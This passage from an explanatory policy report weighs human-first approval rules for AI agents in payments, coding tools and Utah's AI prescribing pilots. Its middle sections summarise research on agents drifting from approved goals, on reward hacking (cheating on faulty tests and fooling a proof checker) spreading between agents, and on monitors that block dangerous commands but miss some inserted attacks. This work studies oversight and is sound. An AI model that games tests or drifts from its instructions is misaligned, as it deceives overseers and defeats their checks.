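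| Makes small online payments | No separate set-up | Payments of up to €30 each | After €100 in total or five payments, depending on which limit the provider uses |
| Checks an account online | At the first visit | Viewing the balance and the last 90 days of payments | After 180 days |

The exemption for recurring payments has no time limit, so one authentication can cover a subscription for years. The rule for viewing an account balance is stricter, even though viewing a balance moves no money.

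A fixed monthly subscription fits Article 14, but Nora's quarterly flights don't, because their price varies. Another provision would suit a single trip better, because it lets a customer approve a batch of online payments with a code specific to the total amount and the chosen payees. Nora could approve the airline and the hotel together this way, but the code would become invalid if the amount or a payee changed. This would protect her from a different purchase, but she would have to give a new approval whenever a fare changed.

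The regulation requires providers to calculate a fraud rate that combines authenticated and exempt payments, so the rate can't show whether later payments in a series are riskier than the first. Someone who submitted a question to the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, described recurring payments as having "proven to be low-risk", but this was not the EBA's finding.

Even a low fraud rate for later payments would only weakly support letting agents spend money. A thief gains little by paying somebody else's gym membership, so the fixed payee and amount may provide most of the protection. An agent that chooses which hotel to book has no fixed payee or amount. Fraud figures also leave out people who keep paying for a forgotten subscription, which is closer to the problem with Nora's October flight.

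The EU is replacing the underlying law with a Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive. The negotiators' final texts appeared on 23 April 2026. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected formal adoption by early summer, but the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its positions only on 29 October, by 27 votes to none. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, noted on 2 November that Parliament still had to vote and that nothing was law yet. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the new regulation will state more clearly when customers must authenticate and how payments initiated by a merchant are treated.

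### Signed mandates for shopping agents

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases like Nora's. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user or agent has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

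Each mandate can be open or closed. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that an open mandate records the user's goals and limits before the basket is final, and a closed one authorises a specific purchase. Earlier AP2 documents used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" for similar records.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them. If Nora is present, the agent assembles the purchase, and she sees the final price and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. This is final human approval. If she is absent, the process is closer to a stage-based rule:

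1. The agent tells Nora what it thinks she wants, a step required by AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.
2. Nora checks the limits, confirms her identity and approves the open mandates.
3. The agent finds a purchase that fits and signs the closed mandates with its own digital key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies compare the purchase with her limits, using ordinary code instead of an AI model.

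These checks run outside the agent, so a message that tricks the agent cannot raise Nora's budget. The message could still lead the agent to choose a bad hotel within her limits.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including a price range, a total budget, approved payees, a date range, and how often the agent may pay. For the Lisbon trip, Nora could allow two payments totaling up to €900. For her standing instruction, she could allow one payment a quarter, up to four in total. The budget works only if somebody keeps a running total of earlier payments.

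The protocol recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. In one example from its documentation, permission to spend up to $200 on a pair of trainers expires after an hour. An agent waiting for tickets to go on sale might need weeks, during which the user's plans could change.

A merchant can also send the decision back to the user. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes an error message for cases where the merchant or the company supplying the payment details can't resolve a limit. If Nora had asked for a quiet room and the hotel couldn't tell whether one qualified, it could bring her back to approve the final booking.

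These safeguards depend on the mandate Nora signs, which the agent drafts. AP2 requires that an ordinary program, not an AI model, display the mandate and collect her approval. This should stop the agent from showing her one thing and having her sign another, but she may still sign without reading the limits. AP2 also lets the agent's supplier sign on the user's behalf. Anyone checking the signature then has to trust the supplier's word that the user approved.

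Two of the hard cases remain unsolved. Version 0.2 doesn't cover a shopping agent passing its mandate to another agent. And if the meeting moves online, the unneeded hotel booking can still meet every signed limit, so the merchant has no reason to stop it.

### Singapore's framework

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced Singapore's guidance for organisations that use AI agents. The government launched it in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks at the outset, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally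 accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

Limiting risks at the outset requires a human decision even before Nora's. Her employer might restrict the agent to approved travel sites and block its access to payroll before any employee asks for a trip. These limits would protect her even if she wrote a careless request.

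Under the framework, organisations should define important checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions, so that humans remain accountable. A checkpoint before an irreversible payment is mainly task-based because it depends on the action. It would apply whether Nora, another agent or a stranger's email had started the case. This makes it useful when nobody is sure who went first, but it doesn't ensure that a human made the original decision.

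### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues classify agents by what the user does. Applied to Nora's trip, their levels look like this:

| Level | Nora's role | What happens | Who settles the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Nora runs the search; the agent helps on request and may suggest flights | Nora |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and Nora can take over the agent's part | Nora, after editing the agent's draft |
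| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences; she can request changes | The agent, after her feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action | The agent; she can see the plan |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; she can only watch or switch it off | The agent |

Nora makes the initial request at every level, so a rule that required only a request would allow even level 5. A rule that required her to make or approve the plan would allow levels 1 to 3 and exclude levels 4 and 5. But at level 4 she can specify in advance which actions need her approval. A regulator might accept such limits, if they are precise, instead of an approved plan, as AP2 does when the user is absent.

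The levels therefore measure how much the user takes part, but a regulator would still have to specify who may start a case. The names can also cause confusion, because "consultant" refers to different parties in different scales. In another scale that Lassiter and Bent describe, the AI is the consultant and takes part only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

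*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools, model or environment changed.

Nora's standing instruction needs a similar condition. The agent that buys her October flight may run on a different model from the one she instructed in January, or may have gained access to her company's bank account. The rule could require her to reconfirm the instruction after any such change, even if her plans stayed the same.

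A certificate could still be misleading about the risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one simple approval. They leave open how to keep users from approving requests without thinking.

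## What do studies of agents show about human approval at the start?

When a person approves an agent's plan, the approval may cover hundreds of later actions. It protects the person only if they can judge the plan, they still want the same things later, and the agent follows its instructions. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions one at a time, using coding agents, phone apps and simulations.

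### Can people judge a plan before it runs?

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant that drafted a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The six tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Three of the draft plans had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran, and about half could check and correct each action while the agent worked. Some had both options and some had neither, which made four groups.

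Among people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans to produce the right result, the same share as trusted the correct ones. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time without human help. But about 85% of these people also trusted the currency plan, which combined two transactions into one step, so the agent left one out and failed every time.

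Editing helped only a little, raising the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, and it made all three correct plans worse on average. In a simple alarm-setting task, success fell from about 92% to 79%.

Checking each action clearly helped in only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but while carrying it out the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake nobody could have caught by reading the plan. People who could correct the agent's actions got the right result in 22–23% of cases, compared with 3–6% for those who could not.

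The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so its success rates are out of date. The result about trust may stay valid longer, because a better model's flawed plans would probably look at least as convincing.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) used much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked 16 developers to plan two new features for a bookmark manager that none of them had worked on. Each developer planned one feature in the coding agent's ordinary plan mode and the other in Waypoint, a tool the researchers had built. Waypoint sets out the agent's assumptions and main decisions separately, lets the developer comment on each one, and adds a checklist for judging the finished work. Agents then implemented all 32 approved plans without further human help.

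| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' comments, questions and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Developers' own requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Requirements seem more likely to reach the finished software if the plan records them in a form that someone can check, though this comparison is rough because several requirements often came from the same developer. Of the seven requirements that agents neglected in ordinary plan mode, six concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in small pieces, and one concerned the design of the code.

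The study does not show that reviewing a plan improved the software. Every version, including 16 that agents built without a plan, passed all the researchers' tests. Those tests were easy to pass. One version did so, for example, even though the agent had stopped before building the web and mobile parts of its approved plan.

Waypoint also made developers more willing to let the agent go ahead, but they scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer approved the plan without making any comments or requests. When Felder and colleagues interviewed ten other software practitioners, five said they had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could undo it. A stage-based rule that drops the later inspection would remove a safeguard these people relied on.

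In everyday use, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single action, though the figures don't measure how good their judgement is, since a user may reject a good plan or accept a bad one. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 coding runs in which agents with poor plans did worse than agents with none, so the extra thought can be worthwhile.

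### Does a first permission predict what people want later?

Phones already apply one early decision to many later actions. Once a person allows or denies an app access to their location, the phone uses that choice for every later request. Someone who allows access to find a nearby restaurant may also be letting the app collect location data for advertising.

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used protected data and saved some screenshots, which the researchers later showed to the participants. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while the phone's user was playing solitaire. Participants would have blocked about a third of the requests, and at least 80% of participants would have blocked one or more. The phones asked for every permission at installation,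 so the study did not test permission at first use.

A larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each person's phone asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. The researchers compared each person's first answer about an app and a type of data with that person's later answers about the same combination.

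The typical participant's first answer was wrong about 15% of the time. The error rate was about 7% for the just over half who allowed or refused nearly everything, and about 36% for the other 47%, whose answers depended more on the situation. These people cared whether the app was visible on the screen when it requested permission. The errors would have either exposed data they wanted to protect or blocked something they wanted the app to do.

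An expiry date would not prevent most of these errors, because the situation can change within minutes of the first answer. Asking every time is impractical, since the apps requested sensitive data about once every six seconds. In a simulation, asking again whenever an app moved between the foreground and the background barely changed the error rate. A program that predicted each person's answer from earlier answers and the current situation did much better, with an error rate of 3.2% after 12 questions per person.

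The participants' answers had no effect on their phones, so they lost nothing by refusing. More than half the questions were also about one type of data, the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a person is. On the other hand, Wijesekera and colleagues think the real error rate was probably higher than 15%, because a phone's first question is often about a harmless request that is a poor guide to later ones.

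Permission to use location data is also much vaguer than an approved itinerary. If Nora, who asked an agent to book her trip to Lisbon, approved a plan that named the flight and the hotel, she might be less likely to object to it later. But if she gave the agent general access to her email, the phone studies suggest she could easily object to some of what it did there.

### How closely do people supervise a working agent?

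Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user switched this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examined how users' habits changed with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

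Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small. The typical turn lasted only 45 seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

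These figures don't show that experience makes people better supervisors. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that some users may have changed the default settings to suit themselves.

Users who are still asked for approval nearly always give it. The approval rate was 97% in Anthropic's August 2026 figures, and Resilient Cyber gave an earlier figure of 93%. A careful person might approve 97% of requests if almost all of them were safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment to find out what people miss. It had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it.

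Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Asking people less often would therefore not be enough to make them careful.

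The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own work for their approval to offer much protection.

### Does the agent stay with the approved goal?

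An agent may gradually stop pursuing a goal, even one that a person has stated clearly. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by putting AI agents in charge of an imaginary investment fund. For example, an agent might be instructed to choose companies with low carbon emissions. In some runs, it then received emails and news stories urging it to pursue profit. In others, the researchers instructed it to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions.

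All four models drifted from their goal to some extent, and longer detours made the drift worse. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost entirely. Drift was usually greater through inaction, when agents failed to sell the polluting shares they already held. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift. Further tests suggested that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions rather than simply losing track of a distant instruction, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

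Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps.

The researchers then had these models take over from an older one, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the investment tests. In one version, most models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. An agent that takes over someone else's case could likewise carry out each new step properly but leave an earlier error in place.

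Menon and colleagues also replaced the original goal with its opposite after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the original goal. The version of Claude that reasons before it acts was much better at switching. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers rewrote the original instruction without announcing the change, whereas a user would normally send a new message. Still, it suggests that a person who revises an approval midway should check that the agent has changed course.

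However, keeping to a goal is not always good. In a second simulation, agents in an emergency room had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted from its instructions would arguably be acting better than one that followed them.

Both studies gave agents two directly opposed goals, a simpler situation than most real work, and the newest models they tested are about a year old. The studies show that an agent's history can lead it to depart from its instructions, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

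### Can one agent's cheating spread to others?

After a user approves a task, the agent may also read other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when some of that work is dishonest. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

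Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code specially to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. They could therefore follow their instructions only by failing a test.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The accepted cheat showed agents a method that worked and suggested that the system would allow it.

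Cheating also spread without any sign of approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The results differed greatly between models. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

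All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But something similar happened in a research project. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were working on mathematical proofs and found a way to fool the checker. The system automatically added each accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones and reused the trick.

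In Vaid's experiments, the human rule came first and stayed in every agent's instructions, but what agents read later still changed whether they followed it. Someone approving a plan at the start cannot review that later material, because some of it doesn't exist yet.

### How do small risks add up over a long task?

Suppose an agent has a small chance *p* of departing from its approved plan at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes *n* steps without a departure is:

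P = (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without a departure, a 50% chance of completing about 690, and only a 37% chance of completing 1,000. A departure might be as harmless as a badly named file, so these figures don't measure the chance of serious harm.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If one run in ten had a 1% chance of a departure at every step and the other nine had none, the average would still be 0.1% per step, but about 90% of runs would complete 1,000 steps without a departure. The rest would average about ten departures each. Vaid's results suggest that departures do cluster, because agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next.

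Short tests cannot rule out such small risks. Even if the steps were independent, a developer would need to observe about 3,000 of them without a departure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. If the risk rises as the agent's history grows, even many short tests would underestimate it.

### Which checks help while the agent works?

The strongest evidence is for automatic checks on individual actions. In Anthropic's experiment, a separate AI model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the model had allowed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%.

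The step calculation shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose that each departure is a single action and that a check catches the same share of departures as it caught of dangerous commands:

| Check on every step | Share caught | No uncaught departure in 100 steps | No uncaught departure in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 37% |
| Human approval | 13.6% | 92% | 42% |
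| Automatic check | 89% | 99% | 90% |

These figures are probably too optimistic for subtle departures. A check that detects a command to delete a database may miss a harmful pattern spread over many actions, such as the neglect of the research head's students. Automatic checks can also miss deliberate attacks. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, Anthropic's check missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements.

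Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which of the two to use, so the groups may also have differed in how they worked or what they asked for.

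Such checks don't have to interrupt people often. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent can often find a safer method on its own, and only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

When agents share their work, a check has to come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Announcing that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid therefore recommends hidden tests that code must pass before the system accepts it, though none of the experiments included such tests.

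Starting again with a fresh agent may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, 39% did, close to the 32% among agents that had not seen a cheat on the first problem. The models Menon and colleagues tested had inherited an older agent's full history, which may be one reason several of them drifted. But short notes could leave out something important, so the new agent should also receive the original approved instructions.

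Approval at the start is therefore most useful when it gives later checks something definite to enforce, such as a spending limit, a list of files the agent may change, or a requirement with its own test. It is much less reliable as proof that the person understood the plan or would agree to everything the agent later does under it. Even a good checklist leaves some work for people. Waypoint's agents marked 161 of their 210 checklist items as complete and attached evidence, but the other 49, such as whether a page looked right, needed a human to judge the finished result.

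## When does a stage-based rule work better than the alternatives?

A regulator can limit an AI without requiring a human to go first. It can permit some tasks and forbid others, let the AI hand cases it is unsure about to a human, reduce human review as the AI builds a track record, or check a sample of the AI's work afterwards.

Utah's agreement with Legion Health combines all of these with a stage-based rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI may renew psychiatric medicines but may not start them or change a dose. It may not renew controlled substances or antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Physicians review every early case and later a random monthly sample. Because the agreement combines so many safeguards, a good result would not show which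 of them had protected patients.

### Task against stage: a calculation

Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 1% of first prescriptions for acne cream and in 1% of renewals of a blood thinner. A mistake with the cream irritates the skin, which counts as 1 unit of harm. A mistake with the blood thinner may cause a serious bleed, which counts as 100. The numbers are only illustrative. The expected harm per case is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its harm:

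First acne prescription: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Blood-thinner renewal: 0.01 × 100 = 1

A stage-based rule forbids the acne prescription and permits the blood thinner renewal, although the renewal is a hundred times as dangerous. A task-based rule that allowed acne treatment and excluded blood thinners would do much better.

Now suppose that, for both medicines, the AI gets 5% of first prescriptions wrong but only 0.02% of renewals, because by then a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

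| Case | Expected harm if mistakes are equally common | Expected harm if mistakes fall after first contact | Stage-based rule | Task-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First acne prescription | 0.01 | 0.05 | Forbids | Allows |
| Acne renewal | 0.01 | 0.0002 | Allows | Allows |
| First blood-thinner prescription | 1 | 5 | Forbids | Forbids |
| Blood-thinner renewal | 1 | 0.02 | Allows | Forbids |

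With one case of each kind, the AI's expected harm under the stage-based rule drops from 1.01 to about 0.02. Under the task-based rule it rises from 0.02 to about 0.05, so expected harm is now lower under the stage-based rule.

The two rules disagree only about first acne prescriptions and blood-thinner renewals. Let e₁ be the rate of mistakes at first contact and e₂ the rate in follow-up. Let h₁ be the harm of a mistake in the safer task and h₂ the harm in the more dangerous one. The stage-based rule does less harm when e₂h₂ is smaller than e₁h₁, or:

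e₁ / e₂ > h₂ / h₁

A stage-based rule therefore works better when risk varies more between stages than between tasks. In this example, that would require mistakes to become more than 100 times rarer after first contact. In the simulated consultations with Google's AMIE, the share of its treatments that departed from guidelines fell only from 11% at the first visit to 7% at the third. Departing from a guideline is not the same as harming a patient, but this drop is far smaller than the one required.

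The condition is much easier to meet once a task-based limit has excluded the most dangerous work. If the worst remaining mistake is five times as harmful as the mildest, the rate of mistakes has to fall just over fivefold. Utah's renewal list excludes opioids but includes the blood thinner apixaban, so the harm of a mistake still varies widely among the listed drugs.

Patients also need several renewals for each first prescription. Three blood-thinner renewals a year would bring the expected harm in the second scenario to 0.06, more than the 0.05 from one first acne prescription, and the task-based rule would again work better. Clinicians make mistakes too, so the benefit of restricting the AI depends on how it compares with the care patients would otherwise get. If clinicians made as many mistakes as the AI, forbidding the AI to act would prevent no harm and might make patients wait.

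### The EU's risk categories

The best-known task-based rule for AI is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It imposes detailed requirements on high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated.

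Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it runs before or after a recruiter has read the applications. But Article 6 can exempt a system from the high-risk requirements if it only improves the result of work that a person has already completed. Software that polishes the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment might qualify.

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April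 and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

The delay illustrates how much information a task-based rule requires. Someone has to decide in advance which uses are dangerous and then work out what would make a system safe for each. A stage-based rule requires only proof that a human made the original decision, which a pharmacy record can often provide.

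A task category can also be too broad. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave more time. If so, developers of fairly harmless tools face requirements meant for more dangerous tools in the same category. A category can also miss a task that nobody foresaw. For example, a software agent asked to tidy an inbox might start ranking the job applications it finds there. A stage-based rule could stop the agent at that point even if nobody had listed the task, provided that the request to tidy the inbox did not count as permission to assess applicants.

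### Letting the AI decide which cases to hand over

AI-initiated escalation can adjust to the individual case, which neither a stage nor a task category can do. This works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right in 99% of the cases to which it assigns 99% confidence. The level of confidence required should also depend on the harm at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *H* the harm of a mistake and *c* the cost of a doctor's review, measured in the same units. If the doctor would correct any mistake, handing over the case is worthwhile when:

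(1 − p) × H > c

With a review cost of 0.05, the AI should hand over an acne case when its confidence is below 95% and a blood-thinner case when it is below 99.95%. Testing the higher threshold would take about 6,000 cases at that level of confidence. If the AI made no mistakes in them, testers could be 95% sure that it was wrong no more than once in 2,000 cases.

Referral based on the AI's confidence typically fails when the AI is confident but wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 renewals are wrong and the AI refers the 100 in which it has least confidence. If its confidence is a good guide to difficulty, those 100 might include eight of the mistakes. But if the mistakes come from kidney tests that the AI cannot see, it will be just as confident in those cases as in the others, and the 100 will include only about one mistake. Legion's list of warning signs relies less on the AI's general confidence,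 but a patient can still leave out a pregnancy or a side effect. A stage-based rule sends every new case to a person, so it doesn't depend on the AI recognising its own mistakes at first contact.

### Track records and sample checks

A phase-in needs a record of cases similar to those the AI will later handle alone. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Urgent care cases are too different from prescription renewals to serve as that record.

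In a May 2026 letter to Utah's AI office, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that phase-ins make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Phase-ins are meant to reduce review, so this objection is not decisive by itself. It becomes serious if, after review is reduced, the company changes the software or different patients start using it.

Checking a sample afterwards requires complete logs, a random choice of cases and reviewers who can recognise a mistake. It works better for common mistakes than for rare ones. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 10 of them wrong, a 10% sample will include one mistake on average and none in about a third of months. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake, the patient already has the medicine. A doctor can usually stop an unsuitable acne cream and let the skin recover, but a patient on the wrong dose of a blood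 thinner may already have had a bleed.

| Rule | Information it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-based | Proof that a human made the original decision, and when | Permits dangerous follow-up and forbids harmless first steps |
| Task-based | A list of tasks and the harm that each could do | Treats easy and hard cases alike, or omits a task nobody foresaw |
| AI-initiated escalation | A calibrated level of confidence for each case | The AI keeps the cases in which it is confidently wrong |
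| Phase-in | A long record of similar, reviewed cases | The record is too short to reveal rare harm, or no longer fits the software |
| Sample checks | Complete logs, a random sample and capable reviewers | Reviewers miss rare mistakes and find others too late |

### Nolla Health: no human has to go first

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne. The patient pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. They receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

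The pilot limits the task tightly. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that it covers only adults and medicines applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. The AI must choose from preapproved treatment pathways. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI can also issue refills, so one AI may start and continue a treatment that no human chose.

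Human review becomes lighter in three stages, but accounts differ on how often it takes place:

| Patients | ASCO AI in Oncology | Nolla's announcement, quoted by ABC News |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves each prescription beforehand | Two physicians independently approve each prescription beforehand |
| Next 500 | Daily review afterwards | Review of every case afterwards, at least weekly |
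| All later patients | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of a 10% sample, plus every escalation and side effect |

The difference between daily and weekly review matters most in the second stage. With daily review, a doctor could stop an unsuitable cream the next day, but with weekly review the patient might use it for a week.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach 95% in a test of 100 cases only about 6% of the time, so the first stage is a fairly good test for frequent disagreement. It is a poor test for rare harm, because even if none of the first 600 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampled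 review could begin as early as 28 December 2026.

By early December, neither Nolla nor the state appeared to have published any results. Before the launch, the company reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases, but neither figure measures how patients fared.

The calculation above makes acne cream look well suited to a task-based rule because it counted only the harm from the wrong cream. At first contact, the AI could also mistake a skin cancer for a pimple. If this happened once in 10,000 cases and did 1,000 units of harm each time, it would add 0.1 to the expected harm per case, ten times the original 0.01. Most of the risk would then come from the diagnosis, which a rule based on the drug would not account for. The weekly check-ins might catch the mistake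 if the spot does not heal and someone asks why.

Under federal law, the pilot's AI may also count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules.

### Planned learning, or a limit that did not hold?

Utah announced its prescription renewal pilot with Doctronic in January 2026 and allowed first prescriptions nine months later. In January, State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilots, said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". The Utah Office of AI Policy also stressed that Doctronic's AI would not issue new prescriptions.

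The change could still be part of a planned learning process. The legislature created the office to study how people use AI and to recommend changes to the law, and each pilot is temporary. Nolla's agreement also addresses some of the complaints about Doctronic's. Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board helped develop the acne pilot, whereas the board learned of the renewal agreement only after that system went live. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla's parent company forbids terms of service that limit liability for harm from the AI's output, and requires that the state see those terms before the launch.

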